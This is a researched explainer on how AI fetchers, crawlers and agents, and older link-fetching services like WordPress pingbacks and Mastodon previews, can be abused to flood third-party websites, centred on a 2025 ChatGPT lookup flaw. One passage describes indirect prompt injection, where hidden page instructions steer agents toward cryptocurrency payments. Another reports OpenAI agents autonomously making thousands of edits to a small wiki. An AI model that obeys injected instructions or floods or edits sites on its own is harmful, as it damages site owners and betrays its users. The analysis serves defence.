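# How AI Agents and Crawlers Can Be Used to Amplify Attacks on Third Parties

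## What is an amplification attack, and how can an AI service take part in one?

An amplification attack overloads a website or network using other people's servers. The attacker sends those servers a modest amount of traffic, and the servers, operating normally, send a much larger amount to the target. Attackers have abused the internet's directory servers this way since about 1999. AI services are a newer kind of intermediary. A chatbot with web access retrieves pages for whoever asks, and some AI systems also run searches and fill in forms, so someone who wants to flood, probe or pester a website can try to get an AI company's machines to do it.

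An attack that overloads its target is called a denial-of-service attack. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) defines denial of service as an attempt by one or more machines to prevent a victim from doing useful work. The attacker can exhaust the victim's network capacity, processor time, memory or disk space. A small site whose hosting contract allows a fixed amount of traffic per day may also go offline once an attacker has used up the allowance. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once. The attacker has usually broken into those machines, but reflection and amplification let an attacker add machines that nobody has broken into.

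### Forged senders and large replies

The standard example of an amplification attack uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. A computer sends a short question to a DNS server, and the server sends back an answer. Much of this traffic travels by UDP, a protocol that does not check whether the sender's address on a packet is true. *DNS Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains how attackers exploit this. The attacker picks a question with a long answer and writes the target's address in the sender field, which is called source address spoofing. The server then sends the long answer to the target instead of the attacker.

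*Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* (Ryba, Orlinski and colleagues, 2015) reports that a 60-byte question easily draws a 512-byte answer. Every byte the attacker sends therefore puts eight or nine on the target's connection, and some servers return far more. In March 2013, attackers used more than 30,000 DNS servers against the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, and the flood reached an estimated peak of about 300 gigabits per second.

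The server in the DNS example is a reflector because it sends traffic to a party that never contacted it, and an amplifier because it sends more than it receives. The amplification factor is the amount of traffic that reaches the target divided by the amount the attacker sent. *An Analysis of Using Reflectors for Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Paxson, 2001) points out that reflectors are useful to an attacker even if they send somewhat less than they receive, because they spread out the flood and hide its origin. If an attacker controls *S* machines that each send *F* packets per second, spread evenly over *R* reflectors, each reflector handles *F* × *S* / *R* packets per second. For example, if a thousand machines each send a thousand packets per second through a million reflectors, each reflector handles one packet per second, which its owner is unlikely to notice, while the target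 still receives the full million.

The target can recognise and discard a DNS answer that matches no question, but this helps little once the flood has filled the target's connection. A better remedy is source address validation, in which a network checks that packets leaving it carry genuine sender addresses and drops the rest. If every network did this, the forged question would never get out. CISA recommends it as the first step, and Paxson agreed that it would reduce the threat considerably, but not eliminate it, because some servers fetch things for anyone who asks.

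### Fresh requests from an honest server

Many websites fetch things on a user's behalf. When someone posts a link on a social network, the network's own server visits the page to make a preview, and an online calendar will import another calendar from an address that the user types in. Pellegrino, Catakoglu and colleagues, in *Uses and Abuses of Server-Side Requests*, studied this pattern. It runs as follows:

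1. The user sends the service a message that contains a web address.
2. The service extracts the address, opens a new connection of its own to the server there, and asks for the page.
3. That server does the work of producing the page and sends it to the service.
4. The service passes the page, or something made from it, back to the user.

In an attack, the user is the attacker and the address in step 1 belongs to the target. A chatbot that opens links follows the same four steps and returns a summary or an answer.

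The attacker contacts the AI service from a working address, and the service then contacts the target from its own. The attacker generally has to use a working address because web traffic ordinarily runs over TCP, which requires both sides to exchange packets before any request goes through. Source address validation cannot stop either connection, since neither uses a forged address. Handley and Rescorla describe the same problem in internet telephony, where the message that sets up a call also specifies where the sound or video should go. One message of a few hundred bytes can start a nearly continuous stream to an address the attacker chooses, and they note that the attack is easier to launch because it needs no spoofing. They advise that intermediaries should not arbitrarily relay requests to destinations chosen by a client, but this is hard to apply to a product whose purpose is to open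 whatever page its user names.

Definitions do not yet fully cover this. MITRE's *Network Denial of Service* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes a reflector as a server that responds to a spoofed address, which would exclude the web version. Paxson's older usage is broader. It includes web proxies, which are servers that retrieve pages for others, and it fits AI services better.

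The target also receives different traffic. In the DNS attack it receives an unwanted reply, but in the web version it receives a new request, which a web server is built to answer, so it processes the request and sends back a page. Paxson observed that a site could not filter out requests from proxies without also losing its legitimate visitors. However, Paxson expected proxies to be poorly suited to attacks, because the connection to the proxy is genuine and the proxy's logs show which machine sent the instruction, so one alert administrator could expose that machine. The same should hold for an AI service that keeps logs, but only the operator has those logs, not the target, and the machine they identify may be one the attacker has broken into.

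The target therefore sees the AI company as the visitor. MITRE's *CWE-441*, in a companion catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault, also called the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary forwards a request without preserving who first made it and so appears to be its source. This can hide an attacker or get a request past a firewall that would have blocked it if the attacker had sent it directly.

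An AI service used as the intermediary also has a good reputation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the network addresses that its crawlers and fetchers use and recommends that sites admit its search crawler. It also asks advertisers to check that their bot filters let its crawlers through. Google lets site owners verify its bots by address, and runs them on thousands of machines in many data centres, so blocking a single address achieves little. Older amplifiers also benefited from some trust, and CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* lists the "relative trust of large servers" among the things attackers exploit.

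A target can use the IP addresses that an AI service publishes to block the service's visits. OpenAI lists the addresses of its search crawler separately from those of the fetcher that acts for users, so a site could block the fetcher and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. The block would also stop visits that real users had requested, and it would work only if the attack came from a listed address, which depends on which part of the service the attacker abused.

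### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

People use these words loosely, but the differences decide how much an attacker controls.

A crawler collects pages on its operator's schedule. OpenAI's GPTBot collects material that may be used to train models, and its OAI-SearchBot supplies ChatGPT's search features. The operator's software chooses which pages to visit, and the crawler reads each one and moves on. An outsider can influence its route by publishing links for it to find, but cannot make it visit at a given moment. These crawlers also generally obey robots.txt, a file in which a site states what automated visitors may fetch. Google says its common crawlers always do.

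A user-triggered fetcher visits a page because someone made a request to the service that runs it. NotebookLM, Google's research tool, has one that retrieves the individual addresses its users supply as sources. OpenAI's is ChatGPT-User, which may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Sometimes the user names the page, and sometimes the software chooses it. Like a crawler, a fetcher mostly just reads what it finds, and Google describes the typical case as a single request on behalf of a user. The advantage for an attacker is being able to choose where the fetcher goes and when. Robots.txt offers the target little protection, because Google says these fetchers generally ignore the file when a user has asked for the page, and OpenAI says the file's rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports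 that on December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed wording that had ChatGPT-User comply with those rules.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks through tools such as a browser, email or code. The user sets a goal, and the model chooses sites and steps as it goes, partly based on what it reads. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) contrasts traditional crawlers, which mainly index content, with agents, which run searches, submit forms and complete whole tasks. So while a fetcher can make a target serve pages, an agent could in principle also fill the target's inbox or booking calendar, and a handful of such actions might do more damage than thousands of page views. An attacker can misuse an agent as its user, or influence an innocent user's agent by writing a page that it reads.

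The last two overlap in practice. For example, Google lists Google-Agent, which navigates websites and performs actions for users, as a user-triggered fetcher.

### How one message becomes many

A service that makes one ordinary request for each request it receives is little more than a reflector. The attacker needs a multiplier to amplify the attack.

Fan-out, the simplest measure of amplification, is the number of outgoing requests or actions that a single incoming request triggers. If a service accepts a list of links and opens them all, one message produces as many visits as there are links in the list. Pellegrino and colleagues call such a service a request amplifier. SiliconANGLE reported a flaw of this type in ChatGPT, which did not limit the number of links (*ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns*, 2025). OpenAI disabled the function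 later in the month of that report.

The second multiplier is the amount of data or work each request imposes on the target. A request of a few hundred bytes may make the target's server send a large file or search its whole database, and an attacker who chooses the address can pick one that does this. Some services also enlarge what they forward. Pellegrino and colleagues describe data amplifiers that accept compressed material and send it on unpacked, at roughly a thousand times the size. They checked that live services had the features needed for such a flood, but for ethical reasons did not run one. The total load on the target is the fan-out multiplied by the load from each request. If one message sets off 100 visits, and each visit makes the target send a two-megabyte file, the target sends 200 megabytes because of that message.

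Agents add a third source of amplification, which is the number of readers. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page once, and any agent that reads the page may follow it as if its user had given it. Security researchers call this failure indirect prompt injection. Each additional agent that follows the instruction adds to the effect without further work by the attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live sites with hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The finding does not demonstrate that hidden instructions can direct many agents to one outside website. An attacker using this method would also give up some control, since the timing and size of the attack would depend on whose agents happened to read the page.

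### What falls outside the subject

Four related problems mostly call for other remedies. Botnets are networks of machines that an attacker has broken into and controls, whereas a reflector remains under its operator's control (although Ryba and colleagues note that attackers do use botnets to send the triggering messages). Some attacks run up the AI operator's own bill, which harms the abused service instead of an outsider. Examples are the "denial-of-wallet" attacks in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) and the chains of tool calls in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) that inflate an agent's use of resources. Ordinary overload comes from a misconfigured bot or a sudden crowd of visitors rather than an attacker, though Handley and Rescorla warn that nobody can in principle distinguish such a crowd from a sufficiently subtle attack. Finally, agents can do harm without an outsider's prompting. This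 seems to have happened when OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, describes the edits as autonomous.

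## How were crawlers and link-fetching websites abused before AI assistants?

Long before chatbots could open links, search crawlers, blogs and social networks fetched pages at addresses that outsiders supplied. Attackers used WordPress blogs to flood other websites with requests. For the other systems, the evidence is mainly researchers' tests and cases where websites went down without being attacked.

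### Mock attacks left out for search crawlers

A single web request can do damage if the server runs badly written software. Some early web programs passed part of the requested address to the operating system as a command, so anyone who requested the right address could run a program on the machine. An attacker who did this directly would show up in the target's logs. In *Against the System*, an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, Zalewski (2001) tested whether a search engine would send the request instead.

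Zalewski put a short page on the web and waited a few weeks. The page's links contained mock attack strings that imitated common ways of slipping a command to a server or reaching a forbidden file. AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of other crawlers found the page, collected the links and followed them days later. The logs contain requests from Lycos and AltaVista machines for the attack addresses, exactly as Zalewski had written them.

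The crawlers of the search companies AltaVista, Lycos and FAST followed one link and connected to a port (a numbered entry point on a machine) that websites don't normally use. A crawler that does this can reach mail servers and other programs that weren't designed to receive web requests. Some crawlers were more careful and skipped scripts or unusual ports, but Zalewski judged that most of the powerful ones would follow such links.

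The test showed that crawlers would deliver an attack to an address a stranger chose. No crawler broke into anything, because the vulnerabilities were hypothetical and Zalewski had prepared the unusual ports. The crawlers reflected attacks but hardly amplified them, since one link produced roughly one request per crawler. Using crawlers concealed the attacker but delayed the attack by days or weeks. That delay is tolerable for breaking into a server, but it makes the method nearly useless for flooding one.

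Zalewski also imagined a worm that spreads this way. An infected machine publishes a list of 10,000 addresses containing attack strings, and crawlers visit them all. If one in a thousand works, the attack infects ten new machines. Those publish their own lists and infect a hundred more. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes that crawlers keep finding the new lists and that the lists don't overlap much.

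The article then discusses who is guilty if a crawler compromises someone's system. The person who wrote the page is the obvious culprit but is hard to find, because weeks may pass between publication and attack, and many crawlers of the time kept no record of where they had found an address. The writer may also be innocent, for example a teacher who posted the links as a warning that a crawler cannot understand. Zalewski expected the law to make crawlers' operators filter out attack links or pay the victims, much as it had forced the music-sharing service Napster to filter what its users exchanged. However, he thought reliable filtering was almost impossible because there are so many vulnerabilities, and he noted that some crawlers operate outside American jurisdiction.

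The target can try to protect itself by keeping its software up to date or using robots.txt to turn crawlers away. But a site that blocks crawlers loses its place in search results, and some crawlers ignored robots.txt when they followed a direct link. The missing record looks like the easiest of these problems to fix. If an operator stores the page where its crawler found each link, it can at least trace an attack back to that page.

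Google's crawler, which does not appear in the logs that Zalewski printed, was involved in a later case. In November 2013 the security company Sucuri reported that its firewall had blocked requests to a client's site from genuine Google IP addresses. Googlebot had found links on another website whose URLs contained database attack strings, and was following them to the client's site. Sucuri did not identify who had put the links there. The case confirms that the mechanism worked outside a test, but does not prove that anyone used it deliberately. A site that blocks Google to stop such an attack may also disappear from Google's search results.

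### WordPress pingbacks

WordPress is free software that runs a large share of the world's blogs and websites, each on its owner's own hosting. One of its features, the pingback, tells a blogger that someone has linked to a post. It works in three steps:

1. The site that contains the link sends a short message to the blog, giving the address of the linking page and the address of the post.
2. The blog visits the linking page to check that the link exists.
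3. If it does, the blog can show a notice under the post.

When a blog receives a pingback message, its server requests the page named in the message to check that it links to the blog. The sender chooses that page, so an attacker can send pingbacks to thousands of blogs and name a page on the target's site. Every blog then requests the page. The blogs discard the messages when they find no link, but the target has already served the page to each of them.

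In March 2014 Sucuri reported an attack of this kind that used more than 162,000 WordPress sites against one website within a few hours. The target received hundreds of requests per second. Each request had a random value in its address, so the target had to build the page again instead of serving a stored copy. At a few hundred requests per second in total, each blog contacted the target only once every several minutes on average, so its owner had almost nothing to notice. Paxson had calculated in 2001 how spreading an attack across many reflectors reduces the traffic each one sends.

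Sucuri described another attack in February 2016. It involved only 26,000 WordPress sites but was far more intense, sustaining 10,000 to 11,000 requests per second. The number of reflectors is thus a poor guide to the strength of an attack, which depends on how often the attacker triggers each one and how much work each request causes for the target.

A blog sends one request for each pingback message, so the amplification comes from the work the target does to answer each request. A message of a few hundred bytes makes the target run its page-building software and send a whole page.

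Attackers had many blogs to use because of WordPress's default settings. WordPress shipped with pingbacks enabled, and from version 3.5, released in December 2012, it also enabled the remote interface that receives them. As a result, even owners who had never heard of pingbacks were running sites that attackers could use as reflectors.

WordPress kept pingbacks. Since version 3.9, released in 2014, a blog that checks a pingback includes the sender's IP address in its request, so the target can see where the instruction came from. This removes much of the sender's anonymity but doesn't stop the request, and blogs on older versions did not add the address. Owners could also turn pingbacks off, but the attack rarely gave them a reason to, because sending one extra request every few minutes didn't affect how well their blogs worked.

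### Sixty-eight services that fetch on request

To find out how common weaknesses like the one in pingbacks were among services that open an address for a user, Pellegrino and colleagues tested 68 such services and published the results in 2016. The services included social networks, office software, developer tools, image editors, news readers, sites that take screenshots of web pages, and sites that accept logins from other sites. Six of the ten most visited websites in the world were in the sample. The researchers wrote a program that submitted addresses to each service and ran the servers that the service then contacted, so they could see what it would do without sending traffic to anyone else's servers.

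The researchers classified the services by their flaw, how much of the request or response an attacker controls, who can be harmed, and how the service behaves. The service's behaviour is the most useful of these for understanding attacks on third parties. A service can show several behaviours at once.

| Behaviour | What the service does | Services, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reveals whether a machine, port or page exists at the address | 47 |
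| Bridge | Sends data to programs other than web servers, such as mail servers | 8 |
| Interpreter | Runs the scripts in the page it fetches | 7 |
| Open origin policy | Lets scripts on any other website use it | 4 |
| Proxy | Returns the fetched page unaltered | 3 |
| Storage | Keeps a copy that someone can retrieve later | 1 |
| Amplifier | Sends more requests or more data than it received | 1 |

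The paper gives three different counts of services with a flaw: 52 in the introduction, 54 in the list of contributions and 50 in the results. It also reports that 14 were unaffected. Four screenshot services probably account for the difference between 50 and 54, since the detailed results mark each with a single entry, apparently for a behaviour that isn't a flaw. The paper doesn't explain the 52. By any of these counts, about three quarters of the services had a flaw.

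Most of the weaknesses leaked information. Someone planning an attack often wants to know which machines a target runs and which ports are open, but checking directly would leave the attacker's address in the target's logs. In a probe, the attacker instead asks the service to open an address at the target, and the error message or the time the service takes to reply reveals whether anything is there. Responses from 13 services distinguished open ports from closed and filtered ones, those from 40 did so partly, and those from 15 revealed nothing.

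Bridges were rarer but more dangerous, because they let an attacker communicate through the service with programs other than web servers, for example to send spam through a mail server. Several developers had tried to prevent misuse by checking the address a user entered. In ten services, the check failed when that address redirected to another, because the service followed the redirect without checking the new address.

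The interpreter and amplifier behaviours matter most for flooding. Services that act as interpreters open a page in a full browser, perhaps to take a screenshot, and run any script it contains. An attacker who wrote the page can use the script to make the service's browser send requests to the target, at about 3,000 per second according to earlier research. The script can also request that the service open the page again, which starts more copies of the script. The attacker could then route the requests through a data amplifier to enlarge them.

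The researchers tested the parts of the attack separately but never the full attack, and its weakest point is probably the supply of usable services. They found seven interpreters and one amplifier among 68 services, and nobody knows how long a real service would have let thousands of copies of a script run before its own machines slowed down or somebody stopped them. The study gives much stronger evidence that popular services would scout a target for anyone who asked.

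The researchers then reported the flaws to the developers. Six of the eight services that failed to check addresses properly fixed the problem, but only five of the many that leaked information about other machines did. Most of the rest ignored the report or never replied. Three said they relied on monitoring to catch abuse, and three others did not consider the leak a security risk. Pellegrino and colleagues doubted that monitoring would catch small, targeted misuse, and made eight recommendations, including limits on request rates.

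They suggest that developers fixed the first kind of flaw more often because it was better known. Self-interest would also explain the pattern. A service that accepts any address may give an attacker access to its own files or internal network, while a service that reveals whether a port on someone else's machine is open mainly harms that machine's owner. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

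### Mastodon link previews

In the cases so far, an attacker, or someone imitating one, had to supply the address. Mastodon, a social network of thousands of separately run servers that exchange posts, shows that a link-fetching system can overwhelm a website even when nobody intends harm. Making a preview card for a link usually takes two requests, one for the page and one for a picture. Mastodon servers have traditionally passed on posts without the card, so every server that receives a post fetches both itself.

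A centralised network can fetch a preview image a few times and show it to all its users. In *On Website Technicals (2024-01)*, the diary of a small website about home energy, Hart-Davis (2024) reports that Twitter typically fetched a preview image one to three times, while Mastodon servers fetched it hundreds of times.

A 2017 bug report titled "Mastodon can be used as a DDoS tool" described this problem. The security engineer Chris Partridge later measured it by posting a link to his own site from a small Mastodon server. The site received 381 requests within two minutes, at up to 20 per second. A friend on a midsize server then shared the post, and another 761 requests arrived over the next two minutes, at up to 35 per second. In total, one post of about three kilobytes led to 1,147 requests, and the site sent out 114.7 megabytes in just under five minutes. Partridge calculates the ratio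 of data sent to the size of the post as 36,704 to 1.

That ratio is far larger than the factor of eight or nine for an ordinary DNS reply, but the two aren't directly comparable. Partridge's ratio counts bytes that the target sends out, mostly for the image on the page, while the DNS figure counts bytes that arrive at the target. Spread over five minutes, 114.7 megabytes is only about three megabits per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the estimated peak of the Spamhaus attack. The 1,147 requests are a better measure of the danger, because a site that builds each page on demand has to repeat that work for each one.

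Partridge's own site serves static pages and had no trouble with the traffic. By his count, only about 500 servers took part, out of more than 11,000 at the time, so a better-connected account could have drawn far more traffic. A smaller image would have sharply reduced the data ratio, and if the page hadn't specified a preview image, each server would have made one request instead of two.

Other sites did go down. *Please Don't Share Our Links on Mastodon*, a 2024 complaint from the Linux news site It's FOSS, describes timeouts and unresponsive pages for a couple of minutes whenever the site shared one of its own articles with its roughly 15,000 followers. This happened even though the site used Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of websites and absorbs traffic. In *Mastodon Is DDoSing Me*, Quirk reports the same problem on a personal blog. Quirk had around 26,000 followers and guessed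 that a post reached 6,750 servers, assuming his followers were spread over a quarter of the network. *Link previews should not be generated by each instance*, an analysis from the Mastodon project, gives a measured figure of more than 3,000 hits from one post by an account with 30,000 followers.

Partridge disputes part of the It's FOSS complaint. Loading that site's page without an ad blocker produced 3,740 requests and 267 megabytes of traffic in four minutes, more than all the Mastodon servers had drawn from his own site, and he concludes that the page needed optimising. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most of that traffic went to advertising networks and placed no load on the It's FOSS server. Still, the outages depend on the site as well as on Mastodon, because a server that can return a stored page can handle a thousand visits with little difficulty.

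#### The developers' reply

Renaud Chaput, Mastodon's chief technology officer, answered the complaints in a statement to The Register that Quirk reproduces. Servers now wait a random time of up to 60 seconds before fetching a preview, so the requests do not all arrive together. Chaput did not consider the remaining problem critical. He argued that an account needs followers on thousands of servers to cause much traffic, and that there are "much easier ways" to achieve the same result.

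This is plausible as an assessment of deliberate attacks. Partridge observes that anyone with $20 can knock a small site offline by hiring a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. He also knew of no malicious use of Mastodon previews, but he was concerned that the method is free and takes little or no skill. An attacker also needs fewer followers of their own than Chaput implied, because other accounts can share the link with theirs. In Partridge's test, the friend's share brought in about two thirds of the requests. But an attacker with no following would still have to get a popular account to share the link.

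Quirk's site went down because people liked it enough to share it, so the existence of easier attacks does not address his complaint. The delay should help somewhat. Spread evenly over a minute, 3,000 hits become 50 per second, which a well-configured server can handle and a slow one cannot. But the total number of hits stays the same, and Quirk saw no improvement.

#### A fix that depends on trust

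The obvious remedy is for the server where the post originates to make the preview once and send it along, but other servers would have to trust it. A malicious server could attach a false title and picture to a respectable newspaper's link. If the receiving servers stored the false preview under the newspaper's address, they would also show it to honest users who later shared the same article. *Link previews should not be generated by each instance* proposes tying a received preview to the post it came with, so that a dishonest server could falsify previews only for its own posts. It also considers a list of trusted servers that would make previews for others, and a way for websites to sign their own. Signing would be best in the long run, but it would take years because every website would have to adopt it.

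Progress has been slow. Mastodon's developers first scheduled a fix for version 4.3 and then moved it to 4.4, according to It's FOSS. In September 2025, the developer trwnh submitted a draft standard, *FEP-8967* (2025), which gives servers a common way to mark a link for preview and optionally include the preview itself. A receiving server that trusts the sender can then use the included preview instead of fetching the page. However, according to the draft's note on Mastodon 4.5, Mastodon would mark the link but had no plan to publish the preview data, so each receiving server would still fetch the page.

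In the forum discussion of *FEP-8967*, one developer expected that sharing previews by default could largely end the simultaneous requests. Another objected that the preview might still point to an image on the original website, and every server would then request it from there. A third replied that the sending server could supply its own copy. trwnh regarded the number of requests as the real problem, since a server can send a stored image quickly but has to do more work to build a page on demand. trwnh also pointed out that some other software on the network adds no random delay, so many requests still arrive in a burst at the start.

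Mastodon adopted the format in August 2026, nine years after the first report. The *Mastodon 4.7* release notes (Mastodon, 2026) present it as a step towards letting users choose which link in a post gets a preview. The format could also carry a shared preview, but Mastodon still searches a post for links if another server sends no preview information. Version 5.0, released on December 2, 2026, has a new default robots.txt that disallows the major AI crawlers, according to *Mastodon 5.0* (Mastodon, 2026). The summary of technical changes in *Mastodon 5.0 for Developers* (Mastodon, 2026) does not mention link previews, and neither that summary nor the 4.7 notes shows that Mastodon servers have stopped making their own.

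### One operator or thousands

In all four cases, an outsider supplies an address and a legitimate system requests it under its own identity. The cases differ in who can notice and stop the abuse.

A search company runs its whole crawler, so it can count every request its machines send to a site, slow those requests down, and change the rules for all its machines at once. Most of the services Pellegrino and colleagues tested have the same control over their own requests, but if a flood passed through several services, each operator would see only its own part.

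WordPress is harder to fix because each blog sends the target only an occasional request, so the attack isn't visible from any one blog. Limiting how many requests one blog can send to one site would do little when 162,000 blogs take part. The developers have to fix the software, and then blog owners who may not have updated it in years have to install the fix.

Updating every Mastodon server would not be enough. Each server must fetch a link at least once to make its own preview, so a popular post still causes thousands of requests to the linked site. This duplication comes from the protocol, and removing it requires servers to trust information from other servers.

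An AI company that fetches pages for its users resembles the search company. The requests may come from millions of people, but they all pass through the AI company's systems, so it can set a per-destination limit, which caps how much the service sends to one site across all its users. The company can do this without anyone else's agreement and without relying on other owners to install updates.

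## How could one request to ChatGPT send thousands to another website?

In January 2025, one of ChatGPT's functions had no limit on how many requests it could send to a single website. The German security researcher Benjamin Flesch discovered that anyone could use it to make OpenAI's servers request pages from a website of their choice. He published a test in which one message set off 50 requests. He believed that a single message could set off 5,000, but he never tried it.

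### A lookup function open to anyone

When ChatGPT cited web pages in an answer, it sent their addresses to a separate function on OpenAI's servers. The function requested each page, read its title and returned a short description of the site. Flesch, who posts on Hacker News as bflesch, noticed the calls to this function while watching the traffic between his browser and ChatGPT, and wrote that he spotted the problem in ten minutes.

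An attacker could skip the chatbot and send their own list of links directly to the function. The function required no login, according to *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025), an article by Qrator, which sells protection against such attacks. Another forum user asked why the function was open to users, since the software that wrote the answer should already have its sources. If OpenAI had kept the lookup internal, an attacker would have had to get ChatGPT to cite thousands of pages from one site.

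The AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) contains Flesch's advisory, which describes most of the faults. Each missing check contributed something different to the attack:

| Missing check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| A maximum length for the list | Set off thousands of requests with one message |
| A test for repeated addresses | List the same page many times with slightly different spellings |
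| A limit on requests to one site | Send all the requests to one site at almost the same moment |
| A login | Use the function without an account that OpenAI could suspend |

The length of the list determined how many requests ChatGPT sent, but the volume was dangerous only because every request could go to the same website. If the list had contained 5,000 addresses on 5,000 different sites, each site would have received one request.

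The missing test for duplicates probably mattered less than the coverage suggests. A filter for repeated addresses would not have stopped any of the requests in Flesch's own test, which asked for 50 made-up pages with different names, but a limit per site would have caught them. Flesch also noticed that OpenAI's cache, its store of recently fetched pages, recognised duplicates. He guessed that the function had once had a working check.

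The function also followed redirects, Flesch wrote in another comment from the bflesch account. A list could therefore include harmless-looking addresses that redirected the fetcher to the target. The same was possible with some of the services that Pellegrino and colleagues tested.

The fetcher needed only a page's title, but when Flesch gave it a file of several gigabytes, it downloaded up to ten megabytes. Its requests were also harder to block because they came from many addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI ran it, and Flesch saw them move to new address ranges several times. He supposed that hosting companies had blocked the earlier ranges, while another forum user suspected that OpenAI rotated its addresses to make blocking impractical, but neither had evidence. Blocking also didn't stop the attempts, because the fetcher kept working through its list after the first connections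 failed.

The target could recognise the traffic by the name ChatGPT-User, which appears in the requests in Flesch's log. Flesch called the program a crawler, but that name belongs to OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher. A site could answer every request carrying the name with a brief error instead of a page, although it would still have to handle each connection.

The flaw was an ordinary programming fault that did not depend on a language model, though the function did seem to use one. When Flesch replaced an address in the list with a request for the opening words of the American constitution, the function returned "We the people". He speculated that the function was one of OpenAI's AI agents. He also tried to map OpenAI's internal network by listing internal addresses, but the model invented a plausible title for each one, so the answers revealed nothing about the network.

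### Fifty requests shown, thousands inferred

The advisory says that the 50-link test produces many connection attempts within the same second. Its evidence is four lines from a server log, which show requests from three addresses for two pages. The lines give a date but no time of day, so they are better evidence that several machines took part than that the attempts came within a second. The page names also don't match those the published test would produce, so the log probably comes from another version of the test. Flesch said he had put errors in the published code to stop people from simply copying it.

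The evidence for thousands of requests is weaker. Flesch wrote on Hacker News that one message could trigger 5,000, but also that he "didn't test out the limits" because he might harm OpenAI. Another user asked where the figure came from and got no answer. Qrator quotes the technology news site The Register, which gave a range of 20 to 5,000 or more requests "every second, over and over again". The function made one request for each address in the list, so an attacker would have had to keep sending new messages to sustain that rate.

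Thousands of requests are still plausible. Flesch found no limit on the list, so the ceiling would have come from somewhere else, such as the largest message OpenAI's web servers accepted or the number of connections the fetcher could open at once. He published no measurement of either. If the figure of 5,000 is right and OpenAI's machines could keep up, two messages a second would have produced 10,000 requests per second. That is about the rate of the 2016 WordPress attack, which used 26,000 blogs. (A list of thousands of addresses is itself a large message, so the ratio looks less extreme in bytes than in requests.)

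Whether the connections would have taken a website down depends on the website, as with Mastodon's link previews. Flesch wrote only that they "might overwhelm" one, and he called the volume he had sent to his own server "meager". Some of the coverage was less careful, such as SiliconANGLE's report that an attacker could use the flaw to overwhelm any website they wanted.

Several outlets also repeated a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Flesch had calculated it himself using the public calculator for CVSS, a standard system for rating software flaws, though CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* doesn't mention who assigned it. The score reflects an attack that works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs no account and no action by the victim, and harms a system other than the faulty one. It also assumes a high impact on the target's availability,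 which Flesch had not tested. If that impact were low and everything else stayed the same, the base score would be 5.8. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* reports that the flaw had no number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

Neither the advisory nor the press coverage describes a real attack. The closest evidence is a comment from a Hacker News user who thought "something like this" had recently hit one of their sites but gave no logs or other details. A site owner could easily have mistaken such an attack for a surge of interest from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's records of who sent long lists to the function could show whether any attacks took place.

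### A week of reports

Flesch wrote in his own comments that he spent about a week trying to reach someone who could fix the flaw, though Qrator writes that he went without a meaningful response "for weeks". OpenAI's contact file for security researchers lists an email address and Bugcrowd, a company that receives vulnerability reports on OpenAI's behalf. Flesch tried both. His email got a reply that the mailbox was no longer in use. Bugcrowd's staff asked for videos and screenshots and, he said, would not run his test or pass the report on.

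He then wrote to OpenAI's support and privacy addresses. The replies, which he took to be AI-written, pointed him to an FAQ page. Two reports on OpenAI's pages at GitHub, a site where developers share code, got no response.

Microsoft's security and network teams didn't answer Flesch's emails. When he filled out the company's forms for reporting attacks, he got a separate email for each network address he had listed, and half an hour later another email closing each case. Flesch conceded that his test was too small to trigger Microsoft's attack detection, but he had expected somebody to read the description.

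He also tried to report the problem to Cloudflare, whose network stood between the public and ChatGPT's servers and could have rejected oversized messages. Cloudflare takes reports through HackerOne, whose staff closed his report as "informative" and refused to forward it.

Flesch published the advisory on January 10, 2025, while the flaw was still open. The following week, he mentioned it in a Hacker News discussion, and the press also covered it. OpenAI then disabled the function without an announcement, and Flesch added a note to the advisory that his test no longer worked. He credited the exposure on Hacker News, while CyberScoop credited news coverage. The two came too close together for the timing to show which one mattered, and no known statement from OpenAI explains its decision. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Microsoft for comment, and Qrator reports that OpenAI did not answer The Register's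 questions.

Almost everything known about these exchanges comes from Flesch, who was angry about them. One forum user thought a week was a short time to give a large company, which is reasonable, especially as publication revealed a flaw that attackers could still use. Flesch complained less about the speed of the repair than about the lack of any sign that a person at OpenAI had read the report. At least one of the channels OpenAI advertised doesn't seem to have worked.

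Disabling the function ended this attack. Qrator calls the fix a stopgap because the same fault could return in another feature. Flesch had recommended capping the list of URLs, filtering out duplicates and limiting the rate of requests, but OpenAI has not said whether it added these safeguards to its other fetchers.

### Related flaws in other AI services

General searches of reports from 2025 and 2026 turned up no second AI service in which one message could trigger thousands of requests to an outside website. There may well be others, since the searches did not specifically cover link-preview tools and a company can fix such a fault in its own product without disclosing it. Much of the discussion of denial of service and language models also concerns victims other than outside websites. For example, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, covers resource-intensive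 prompts that exhaust the AI service itself.

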